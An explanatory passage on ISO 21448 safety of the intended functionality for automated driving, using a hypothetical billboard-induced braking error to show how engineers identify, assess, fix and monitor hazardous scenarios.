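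The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The most difficult group is the hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified. Engineers try to discover these through road driving, simulation and varied tests. They also try to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios.

Suppose a customer's car brakes hard for a van pictured on a billboard. Engineers first reconstruct the event from the car's data. They then identify the triggering condition, which is a large picture of a vehicle above the road, and the design insufficiency, which is that the software doesn't check whether the van touches the ground. This moves the scenario from the unknown hazardous group to the known hazardous group.

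Engineers then assess how severe a resulting crash could be, whether the drivers involved could prevent it, and how often cars pass such billboards. If the risk is too high, they can change the software, add a sensor or restrict where the function operates. A height check might fix the billboard error, but they would also have to test it on hills.

After changing the system, developers repeat the original scene with different pictures, heights, speeds and light, and rerun older tests to check that the change hasn't caused new failures. Before release, they compare the remaining risk with acceptance criteria set in advance. ISO 21448 doesn't set a universal threshold, so two manufacturers can both follow the standard and accept different failure rates.

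After release, the manufacturer has to keep monitoring the cars. If a later report shows that one missed a real van at the top of a hill, engineers will have to reconsider the height check and repeat the process.
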